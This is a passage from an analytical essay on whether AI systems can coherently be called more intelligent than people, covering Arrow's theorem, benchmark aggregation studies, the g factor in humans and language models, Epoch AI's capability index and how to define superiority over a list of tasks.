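Anyone who distrusts the size of the scores can use only the order in which the systems finish on each ability, much as an election uses only the order in which voters rank the candidates. But in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of this kind can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply the theorem to words such as "healthy" and "intelligent", with abilities in place of voters. It holds whenever there are at least three systems to rank and a finite number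 of abilities, more than one. These are the conditions, stated for intelligence:

- The ranking depends only on who is ahead on each ability. It ignores the size of a lead and makes no comparison between a lead on one ability and a lead on another.
- The result is a proper ranking. Of any two systems, at least one is at least as intelligent as the other (completeness). If A is at least as intelligent as B, and B is at least as intelligent as C, then A is at least as intelligent as C (transitivity).
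- The method produces a ranking for every possible combination of scores (unrestricted domain).
- If A is ahead of B on every ability, A is ahead overall (weak Pareto).
- The comparison between A and B depends only on how A and B do on each ability, and not on how some third system does (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single ability decides every comparison in which one system is ahead on it (non-dictatorship).

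Majority voting among the abilities shows where the trouble starts. Suppose three systems finish in these orders:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | B | C |
| Translation | B | C | A |
| Negotiation | C | A | B |

Suppose A, B and C are compared on mathematics, negotiation and translation. A is better than B at mathematics and negotiation, B is better than C at mathematics and translation, and C is better than A at translation and negotiation. If whoever is better at most of the abilities ranks higher, then A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, so the ranking is circular. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

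A different method could break the circle, but only by letting one ability override the other two. Suppose that whenever mathematics and translation agree on a comparison, their agreement decides it. They both put B above C, so B is above C overall. If A is also above C, the ranking matches mathematics but contradicts the other two abilities. If A is not above C, then B is above A, which matches translation but contradicts the other two. Arrow proved that, under the independence condition, an ability that overrides the others in this way must also do so in every other comparison, which makes it a dictator. If agreement between mathematics and translation is not enough to decide a comparison, a similar argument shows that negotiation is the dictator.

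According to D'Ambrosio and Hedden, a word governed by all of Arrow's conditions would be incoherent. People could say that one mind was more intelligent than another in some respect, but never overall. This is essentially Kelly's claim, with a much better argument. But D'Ambrosio and Hedden find such incoherence implausible for most such words, because people use them successfully all the time, so they conclude that at least one of the conditions doesn't apply. They regard weak Pareto as almost incontestable. Giving up non-dictatorship would mean that the smallest lead on one ability outweighed any deficit on all the others.

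They also consider restricting the combinations of scores that a method has to handle. Their example is "intelligent". A person with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning is so unlikely that a method might reasonably not cover that case. This restriction helps much less with AI, because systems far above people at one thing and far below them at another are common. It may not help much even for people, since other theorems reach similar conclusions when a method has to handle fewer combinations.

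### Ways out of the theorem

An incomplete ranking leaves some pairs of minds unranked. The simplest one counts one mind as at least as intelligent as another only if it is at least as good on every ability. The first AI and the person are then unranked, while the later AI is superior because it dominates the person. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a proof by the economist John Weymark that no other incomplete but transitive ranking treats all abilities alike, ranks a dominating system above the one it dominates, and meets Arrow's conditions on order, independence and unrestricted domain. But they think this ranking leaves far too many pairs unranked. For example, it ranks no human as more intelligent than a squirrel, because squirrels are better at tasks involving acorns.

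The requirement to treat all abilities alike is a weak point in this proof. Fairness requires citizens' votes to count equally in an election, but it doesn't require arithmetic and spatial reasoning to count equally in a ranking of minds. An incomplete ranking could instead put one mind above another whenever the first is ahead on every acceptable weighting. Humans would then rank above squirrels, because squirrels would come out ahead only if acorn-related skills were given far too much weight. This ranking has fewer gaps, but it depends on how large each lead is, which Arrow's first condition rules out.

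Someone who accepts the circles, and so gives up transitivity, can keep majority voting. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, among methods that use only order, majority voting is the only one that always gives a result, treats all systems alike, treats all abilities alike and lets any improvement break a tie. A few philosophers, such as Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, accept circles for "better than", though most do not. Circles would be especially awkward for Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one, because a long series of improvements might end with a machine worse than the first.

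D'Ambrosio and Hedden are most sympathetic to taking into account the size of a lead in each ability. This requires a scale on which differences are meaningful. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has this property, though its zero point and the size of its unit are conventions. If each ability had an interval scale, and if we could say how large a gain in mathematics equals a given gain in negotiation, weighted averages would meet all of Arrow's other conditions.

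Length and mass are on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as heavy as another. If every ability had a ratio scale, one could compare percentage leads and multiply scores instead of adding them. Multiplying would solve the problem of the 200 marks, because doubling everyone's marks for negotiation doubles both the AI's product and the person's, which leaves their order unchanged. But mental abilities rarely have an obvious zero. It is hard to say what it would mean to have no ability to negotiate, or exactly twice as much as somebody else.

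Adding and multiplying both leave open how much weight each ability gets. Unless something else narrows the choice, infinitely many methods are acceptable, and the comparison is vague in the same way as the comparison of Bill's and Suzy's health. D'Ambrosio and Hedden accept this result. It is a real concession to Kelly, but "more intelligent" would be vague rather than meaningless.

Different abilities may also need different kinds of scale. Chess ratings form something like an interval scale, because the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win and the zero point is arbitrary. The number of digits someone can repeat from memory is on a ratio scale. Judges may be able to agree only on the order of essays by quality. D'Ambrosio and Hedden mention theorems by Anna Khmelnitskaya, some with Weymark, that establish new impossibilities for mixtures of scales. If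 these theorems apply to "intelligent", the threat of incoherence returns.

In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and the philosopher Jacob Nebel argue that the impossibility depends on too restrictive a view of how measurement limits the ways of combining dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe Nebel's related argument that the standard framework cannot distinguish a real change from a change of notation. If every object's mass doubled, the numbers would change just as they would if the unit were halved. A method that has to ignore the change of unit must therefore ignore the doubling too. Nebel proposes that methods use quantities, such as 70 kilograms, instead of bare numbers, such as 70.

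On this view, the examiners who began marking negotiation out of 200 made a simple mistake by keeping its weight at 0.25 when each mark now stood for half as much as before. If they had halved the weight, the AI would have stayed ahead by 76.25 to 67.5. Rescaling is then a less serious problem than it first appears. But even with a better theory of measurement, somebody still has to decide how much skill at negotiation is worth a given amount of skill at mathematics.

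### Evidence from AI benchmarks

People who run AI benchmarks have to combine results from many tasks, and they sometimes include human scores. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) applied several voting methods to the results of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. On SuperGLUE, people ranked fourth by average score but first by three of the voting methods. One counts the tasks on which an entrant came top. Another gives one point for first place on a task, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. The last counts how many rivals an entrant beats on a majority of tasks and subtracts the number that beat it. On GLUE, changing the method moved people up by as many as 13 places.

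These AI systems are long out of date, so the results don't show who is ahead now. But in this case, whether machines had overtaken people depended on how the scores were combined. Rofin and colleagues also looked for weights that would make each SuperGLUE entrant the winner, meaning that it would lose to no rival in a weighted vote among the tasks. They found such weights for 10 of the 22 entrants and proved that none existed for the other 12.

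*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies Arrow's theorem to benchmarks. In one example, three models are ranked on nine tasks. They finish in the order 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, 2, 3, 1 on three tasks and 3, 1, 2 on two tasks. If each model gets a point for every rival it beats on every task, models 1 and 2 tie with ten points each. If a fourth model is then added and finishes immediately behind model 2 on every task, model 2 gains nine points but model 1 gains only six, because the fourth model beats it on three tasks. Model 2 now leads, although the original three models perform exactly as before. This scoring method, which several well-known benchmarks use, therefore breaks the independence condition.

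Zhang and Hardt then measured how easily such irrelevant changes could reorder the models on 18 real benchmarks. They added weaker models to the 11 benchmarks that combine rankings. For the seven that average scores, they made changes such as mixing random labels into a task's answer key, which squeezes the scores together without changing their order, much as marking a test out of a smaller total would. The more the models' rankings differed from task to task, the more these changes could alter the overall ranking.

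This is a problem for tests of general intelligence, because a test of many different abilities is likely to contain this kind of disagreement. But Zhang and Hardt measured the largest reordering that irrelevant changes could produce, so ordinary changes may affect the ranking less. No irrelevant change could rank a model below one that it beats on every task.

Developers can also influence a ranking by training on the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats this as a kind of election manipulation, in which a developer uses a certain amount of resources for each task it adds to the training data. A model that loses to a rival on five out of nine tasks needs to overtake it on only one of them to win a majority, so an improvement on one narrow task would greatly change the model's overall position.

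Arrow's theorem shows only that every method must fail for some combination of results, so it matters which combinations occur in practice. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues investigated this for majority voting in *Beyond Arrow* (2026). They used results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and treated criteria such as accuracy, speed and brevity as the voters. On the formal logic questions, they found the same circle as in the table above. GPT-4 was more accurate and briefer than Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster and briefer than GPT-4. By trying different sets of three criteria, they found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

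They also identified three conditions, any one of which guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other requirements. The results are "single-peaked" if the models can be arranged in a line so that each criterion has one best model and the others get steadily worse on either side of it. For example, a line from small to large models might have the fastest at one end and the most accurate at the other. The results are "group-separable" if every selection of three or more models contains a group that is, on each criterion, either entirely above or entirely below the rest. Both guarantees require an odd number of criteria. The results are "distance-restricted" if no two criteria disagree about the order of more than one pair of models.

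Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and criteria. In 46.5 percent of them, at least one of the conditions held in all 57 subjects. Majority voting can also give a consistent ranking when all three conditions fail. Across all the individual cases, including those that met a condition, it produced a consistent ranking 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 66.6 percent for random rankings. But this figure overstates how well majority voting works, because four of the six criteria were slightly different ways of counting correct answers. With three of those as the voters, there were no circles. With one measure of accuracy, plus speed and brevity, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in only 80.8 percent of cases.

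They also examined two collections of results from older machine-learning programs that sort data into categories, PMLB and OpenML. The table compares these with the MMLU results for accuracy, speed and brevity.

| Results | Criteria | At least one condition holds | Majority voting ranks everything consistently | One system beats every other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, speed, brevity | 65% of 4,731 cases | 81% | 84% |
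| PMLB | Accuracy and two kinds of robustness | 27% of 63 datasets | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, running time | 5% of 80 datasets | 50% | 76% |

The last column matters most for a claim of superiority, which doesn't require a complete ranking of all minds. The AI only has to come out ahead of the people in the comparison, so circles among the minds below it don't matter. On OpenML, where the criteria conflicted most, there was still an overall winner about three times out of four.

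These percentages don't directly apply to intelligence. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, and the rankings were based on criteria such as accuracy and speed, not mental abilities. Speed and accuracy tend to conflict because a larger model usually takes longer to answer. Mathematics and negotiation need not conflict, and if the systems that are best at one also tend to be best at the other, circles and reversals should be much rarer than on OpenML.

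## Whether abilities rise together in people and in AI systems

If whoever is better at one thing is usually better at the others too, most weightings give nearly the same ranking, so the choice of weights matters much less.

The essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) explains general intelligence by comparing it to physical strength. Mike Tyson could beat the essayist's grandmother at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping. "Stronger" conveniently summarizes these facts because they usually go together. The essay concedes that "strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights.

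A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one, and is negative if one falls as the other rises. The essay gives a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Suppose one university counts mathematics three times as heavily as verbal skill and another does the reverse. If scores followed a bell curve and the two parts were unrelated, the universities would agree on the better of two random applicants about 70 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.72, they would agree about 87 percent of the time.

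### The g factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, underlies performance on all of them. The pattern itself is well established. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores.

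Researchers extract *g* by factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could produce the observed correlations. With one hidden quantity, the model for each test is:

score = loading × *g* + remainder

A test's loading measures how closely its scores follow *g*, and the remainder reflects luck and skills specific to that test. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a mental rotation test with a loading of 0.6 should then correlate at 0.48. The analyst finds the loadings whose products best match the table of correlations, and adds a second factor if the match is poor. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation, called the first component. With ten tests, it captures 55 percent of the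 variation if every pair correlates at 0.5, and 10 percent if the tests are unrelated.

Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from the theory that a single mental capacity causes it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern doesn't require such a cause. If the mind had 1,000 small, independent skills and each test drew on a random 500 of them, any two tests would share about 250 skills and correlate at about 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would again explain about 55 percent of the variance, even though no single ability caused the correlations. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who has called *g* a statistical myth, points out that factor analysis produces a general factor from any set of tests that all correlate positively, so finding one is no evidence of a common cause. The pattern could also arise because abilities help each other develop, as when a child who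 reads well learns more mathematics.

Defenders of *g* reply that independently built tests yield *g* scores that correlate above 0.95, and that these scores predict education, job performance and health. This is good evidence that *g* is useful and depends little on the choice of tests. It is weaker evidence of a single cause, because two large collections of tests would also agree in Thomson's model, and a broad sample of useful skills should predict success at work.

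A general factor, *g*, accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores on mental tests, which leaves plenty of room for separate strengths. This is a reply to the psychologist Howard Gardner's objection that a single number hides distinct intelligences, such as musical and interpersonal ability. The psychologist John Carroll's widely used classification puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

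The cause of the correlations hardly matters for ranking people, because whatever it is, the correlations lead different weightings of abilities to similar rankings. The cause matters much more for AI. If *g* results from the way human skills overlap and develop, machines with a different design may have no such factor. A comment under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly describes *g* as a correlation among specialized parts of the human mind that "need not exist for AIs".

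### Common factors among language models

Early studies of language models disagreed about how many factors underlie their abilities. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), applied factor analysis to models instead of people and found three factors, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), tested 591 models and found one strong general factor that accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation on 12 tests. They preferred to call this factor "achievement" because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to reason about something new.

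Most later studies also find a dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 19 sets of difficult puzzles, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used ten general benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five main benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) examined how many dimensions are needed to describe a large table of scores.

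| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | One factor has 72% of the variation that the tests share |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | A single general factor across the benchmarks |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | The first component has 90% of the variation |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | A small number of factors that resemble skills |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Two dimensions predict missing scores best, and the first dominates |

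These percentages aren't directly comparable, because they depend on how many tests were used and how similar the tests were. But the pattern persists in recent models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first component explained 79.4 percent of the variance in scores among frontier models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gave each of 733 model versions a single capability number and used it to reproduce the models' scores on 40 measures. The median correlation between the real and reproduced scores was 0.88.

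One reason to be careful with these results is that newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers enough years. The research group Epoch AI, which found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, warns about this effect. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Models that scored above the average for their time on one test therefore still tended to do so on the others.

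Size has a similar effect. Kearns found that the average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for each model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The dominant factor also depended on the method. When Kearns converted the scores to allow for guessing and for their S-shaped rise with ability, it split into two factors, which accounted for 41 and 36 percent of the shared variation. Kearns attributes the dominant factor to size, but the split was almost the same when the analysis kept the conversion but did not control for size. Thomson's warning applies here too, because the number of factors in an analysis is not the number of mechanisms inside a model.

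In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard that Kearns used. Many of the entries were modified copies of a few originals, which makes the largest samples less impressive than they look. Hardy and colleagues also found a strong general factor, and ranking the models by it produced an order that correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90 percent of the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top tenth under the new ranking, but only one model stayed in the top 1 percent. So when abilities are correlated, it can be clear which models are broadly better but still unclear which is best.

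Even a genuine common factor has two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls them "deep" and "contingent". The deep explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who increase it improve performance on all of them. The contingent explanation is that the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers spend money on improving each.

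Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation. The first component in its analysis accounted for about half the variation, and the second was weak and only borderline significant. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at working through long computer tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the improvement apparently hadn't carried over fully to other abilities.

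### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI uses the common factor to put models and benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives a count of 41 benchmarks. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so a simple average would favour models tested on easy ones. The index avoids this by using item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams.

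Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

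A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that make the known scores likely. Each model gets a capability number with a range of uncertainty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as Celsius assigned numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, but on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation. *Messier* (2026) applied a similar method to a separate collection of results from AI agents, and its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with Epoch AI's.

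This index does not answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that every weighting is arbitrary. Nobody chooses its weights by hand, but the equation still weights the benchmarks. A benchmark whose results had no connection with results on the others would have a nearly flat slope and would barely affect a model's capability number. The index therefore measures what the benchmarks have in common, which need not be what anyone cares about. A hospital, for example, might care most about an ability that has little to do with the rest.

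The index's scores are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that Epoch AI doesn't tie them to any outside quantity, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 may not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The index is therefore better evidence of how models rank than of how far apart they are.

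### Why people don't fit on the same scale

The index ranks AI systems against each other, so a claim of superiority requires adding people to it. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes what went wrong when researchers tried this. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

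If a person scores above 50 percent on the puzzles and below 50 percent on the science questions, Epoch AI's equation places that person's capability between the two difficulties, so the science questions must be harder. If a model does the reverse, the puzzles must be harder. The equation therefore can't fit both sets of scores with a single pair of difficulties.

Abilities could rise together among people and among AI systems, but not across the two groups combined. Suppose two people score 20 and 30 for science and 80 and 90 for puzzles, while two AIs score 60 and 90 for science and 30 and 50 for puzzles. Within each group, the second member scores higher than the first on both tests. But across all four, high science scores tend to go with low puzzle scores. A general factor among people and another among AIs therefore don't provide a common scale, however strong each one is.

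Researchers who compare groups of people say a test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in each group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues against treating a model's score on a human test as equivalent to a person's without checking for this. Haznitrama and colleagues found a possible failure of invariance in a game where players search boxes for hidden tokens. The 11 human participants mainly had trouble remembering their moves, and scored about 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. The sample of people is tiny, but the results suggest that the game can be hard for people and models for different reasons.

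The Policy Lab gave every model and every group of people four capability scores. Their names reflect the benchmarks that defined them: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and legacy question answering. In the Lab's results from late summer 2026, the best models had probably passed every human group on the scientific scale, including committees of experts. On the agentic scale, they roughly matched a skilled generalist. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not experts. The fourth scale is not very informative about current systems because nobody had run its main benchmarks on them.

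The scientific result is less impressive than it sounds. On one chemistry test, human experts scored 43 percent and the best model 81 percent, but such tests mainly measure recall across a whole field, which is only part of doing science. The data were also sparse, covering just 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs differed from the rest, placing the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence.

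Having four scales also brings back the problem of weighting, unless an AI is ahead on all of them.

### The uneven profile of current systems

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof-checking software, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists other recent achievements, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

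Yet some leading models often guess when they don't know a simple fact. In the same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's October figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 50 percent. These rates don't measure how often the models lack an answer, and without a human score on the same questions, we can't tell whether people do better. But they do show that a model with extraordinary mathematical ability won't necessarily recognize the limits of its knowledge. The weakness is avoidable, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed only 4 percent of the time.

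It is unclear whether AI abilities are becoming more even. Krakauer found that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began to emphasize long reasoning. The drop could mean models were becoming more specialized, but the later group contained only four models. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a single pool, the share stayed above 90 percent.

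Krakauer also reports that most correlations between benchmarks turned negative after removing the first component, and interprets this as a sign of specialization. Some of this effect is arithmetic, because the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero. Five such remainders will correlate at about −0.25 on average whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The differences between pairs of benchmarks are more informative. Scores on competition mathematics and hard science questions still rose together, while models that were unusually good at elementary arithmetic problems tended to do worse on the hard science questions than their overall level would suggest.

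Hardy and colleagues found a possible trade-off in training. After allowing for general ability, they found that some methods that made models better at following instructions were associated with lower scores on a test of flexible reasoning about stories. But particular weaknesses can disappear quickly. The five Claude models that stood out in Epoch AI's analysis were relatively weak at advanced mathematics, and about a year and a half after the newest of them came out, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

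An AI can also surpass people at every ability by very uneven margins. If the better of the two people above scores 30 for science and 90 for puzzles, an AI with 95 and 92 leads by 65 points on one and 2 on the other, so it is ahead however the two are weighted. Superiority therefore depends on whether the AI's weakest abilities pass the human level. The Policy Lab projects that, if recent trends continue, the best models will reach domain experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by mid-2028. The projected dates are later in some of the runs that placed people differently, and they cover only abilities that somebody has tested. If the deep explanation of the common factor is right, untested abilities will probably improve as well, but if the contingent one is right, they may lag until developers have a reason to work on them.

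## Better at virtually everything: which tasks, and better than whom

An AI that was at least as good as people at every task, and better at some, would be ahead however anyone weighted the tasks. Defenders of superiority can therefore try to avoid having to weight the tasks by defining a superior AI as one that beats people at every task that counts. Good's and Bostrom's definitions both work roughly this way. But someone still has to decide which tasks count and which people the AI must beat, and much of the vagueness in "more intelligent" returns in those two decisions.

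### Tasks that no machine could win

Some tasks leave no room for improvement. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine will ever play it better. In principle the same is true of checkers because, as Ismail notes, researchers showed in 2007 that the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Good's requirement that a machine far surpass people at all their intellectual activities is therefore impossible to meet if taken literally. Ismail's definition avoids this problem by requiring the machine to outperform people in only one game. In the others it must not be outperformed or play below average, so a draw is enough. "Better at everything" makes more sense if it means "never worse, and better at a great many things".

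Other tasks exclude machines by definition. An AI could study a woman's diaries, interview her relatives and answer questions about her childhood more accurately than she can, but it still wouldn't be the person who remembers that childhood. If being that person is a task, only she can do it, however intelligent anyone else is. Every other human also has a task like this that she can't do. If such tasks counted, nobody could be better than anybody else at everything, which is a good reason to leave them off the list.

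A sensible rule is to count a task only if we can describe success without saying who achieves it. Giving an accurate account of a particular woman's first day at school qualifies. If nobody recorded the day, she will beat the AI, but only because she has information it lacks. Whether to correct for that advantage depends on whether accumulated knowledge is part of intelligence, which people dispute.

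The rule is harder to apply to care. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the novelist Robert Heinlein's list of things a human being should be able to do, which includes solving equations, butchering a hog and comforting the dying. An AI might find kinder words than any nurse, but a dying man may want a person at his bedside, and then success depends on whether the comforter is human.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes that tests of AGI use tasks people value, whether the value is economic, social or artistic, and that an AI be judged by what it can accomplish, not by how it works. These two principles conflict when the task is keeping someone company at a bedside, because people value human company partly for reasons that have nothing to do with what the companion accomplishes. It seems fair to leave that task out of tests of intelligence, but an AI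 could then be better at every task tested and still be a poor substitute for humans in some of the things people care about most.

### Taste and bodies

For some tasks, who does better depends on who is judging. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, call the quality of creative work "highly subjective". They propose testing abilities that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking, instead of creativity itself. Such tests are easier to score, but someone could do very well on them and still write dull novels.

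A more direct method is to show readers two poems, one by a person and one by an AI, without saying which is which. If 60 out of 100 readers prefer the AI's poem, the AI has won among those readers, but a different hundred might prefer the person's. An AI could address this difference in taste by writing a separate poem for each reader. If all of them then preferred the AI's work, it would have won by every taste in the group, and nobody would need to decide which poem was really best. Readers who like a poem less once they know a machine wrote it are more like the man who wants a human at his bedside.

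Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence must include physical skills. Morris and colleagues argue that an AI doesn't need a body to count as AGI, but must be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask for help. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed five tests of AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. An AI could fail that test and still meet Morris and colleagues' definition. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition limited to cognitive tasks isn't truly general, because it leaves out skills such as walking. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further and requires a superintelligence to have a nearly perfect score for embodiment.

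The line between cognitive and physical tasks is vague. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, and one of them, "generation", covers motor movements as well as speech and text. A surgeon has to decide where to cut and then make the cut, and both rely heavily on the brain. Someone can avoid most of the trouble by claiming only that an AI is better at cognitive tasks. That narrower claim is probably enough for people who worry about an AI designing weapons, but it is not very useful to businesses that do physical work, such as plumbing firms.

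### Counting the wins

The phrase "virtually all" lets someone defend the claim that an AI is superior even if it does worse than a human at a few tasks. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) illustrates Bostrom's definition with a diagram of 20 domains, in which a superintelligence outperforms a human in 17, or 85 percent. Many people would hesitate to call that virtually all.

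The percentage means little until someone decides what counts as one task. If a critic splits each of the three domains where the AI loses into ten, the same AI wins only 17 out of 47, or 36 percent. Splitting can also help machines. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another. If a list counted each of these as a task and added a thousand other human activities, a pocket calculator would be superhuman at more than 99 percent of the list.

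Counting wins therefore weights each ability by its number of entries on the list. Requiring the AI to win at every task avoids this, because extra entries can only give it more chances to fail. But then failing a single task disqualifies it, so any definition of superiority based on a list has one weakness or the other. In Ismail's proof, for example, the machine loses at one specially chosen game.

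Grouping similar tasks helps with the padding. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* sorts tasks into families and compares an AI with teams of experts on each family. For every family it calculates a margin:

margin = average lead / (standard deviation of the leads / √number of tasks)

The AI wins a family if the margin reaches a threshold (the paper suggests 2), and its coverage is the share of families it wins. All 810,000 multiplications could then go into one family and count once. But somebody still has to choose the families, and splitting a family has the same effect as splitting a task.

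The margin also measures how confident the testers can be that the AI leads, rather than how large its lead is. Suppose an AI leads the experts by an average of 1 point, and its leads on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 10. With 100 tasks in the family, the margin is 1 and the AI doesn't count as superhuman. With 400 similar tasks, the margin is 2 and it does, although its average lead is still 1 point. A test like this can show that an AI is better than the experts, but not that it greatly exceeds them, which Bostrom's definition requires.

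*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* argues that as machines take over more activities, it gets harder to defend the idea that their general intelligence is about equal to humans'. That idea assumes that for every activity machines dominate, such as chess, there is another that humans dominate, such as perception. Prominent computer scientists once declared that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go, and machines have done both.

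The paper's other reply is that the idea relies on a parochial scale of intelligence, with a mouse at one end and Einstein at the other. There may be far more room above Einstein than between Einstein and the mouse. This is a good reason to think machines could be far ahead of people at some activities, but it doesn't show that they will be ahead at nearly all.

The balancing argument also has a mathematical flaw. People can describe new tasks forever, and when the supply is unlimited, pairing each machine victory with a human one doesn't show what proportion of tasks each side wins. For example, one can pair every whole number that isn't a multiple of ten with its own multiple of ten (1 with 10, 2 with 20, 3 with 30 and so on), even though only one whole number in ten is a multiple of ten. Similarly, there could be a human victory for every machine victory even if machines won nine times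 out of ten.

### How long the list should be

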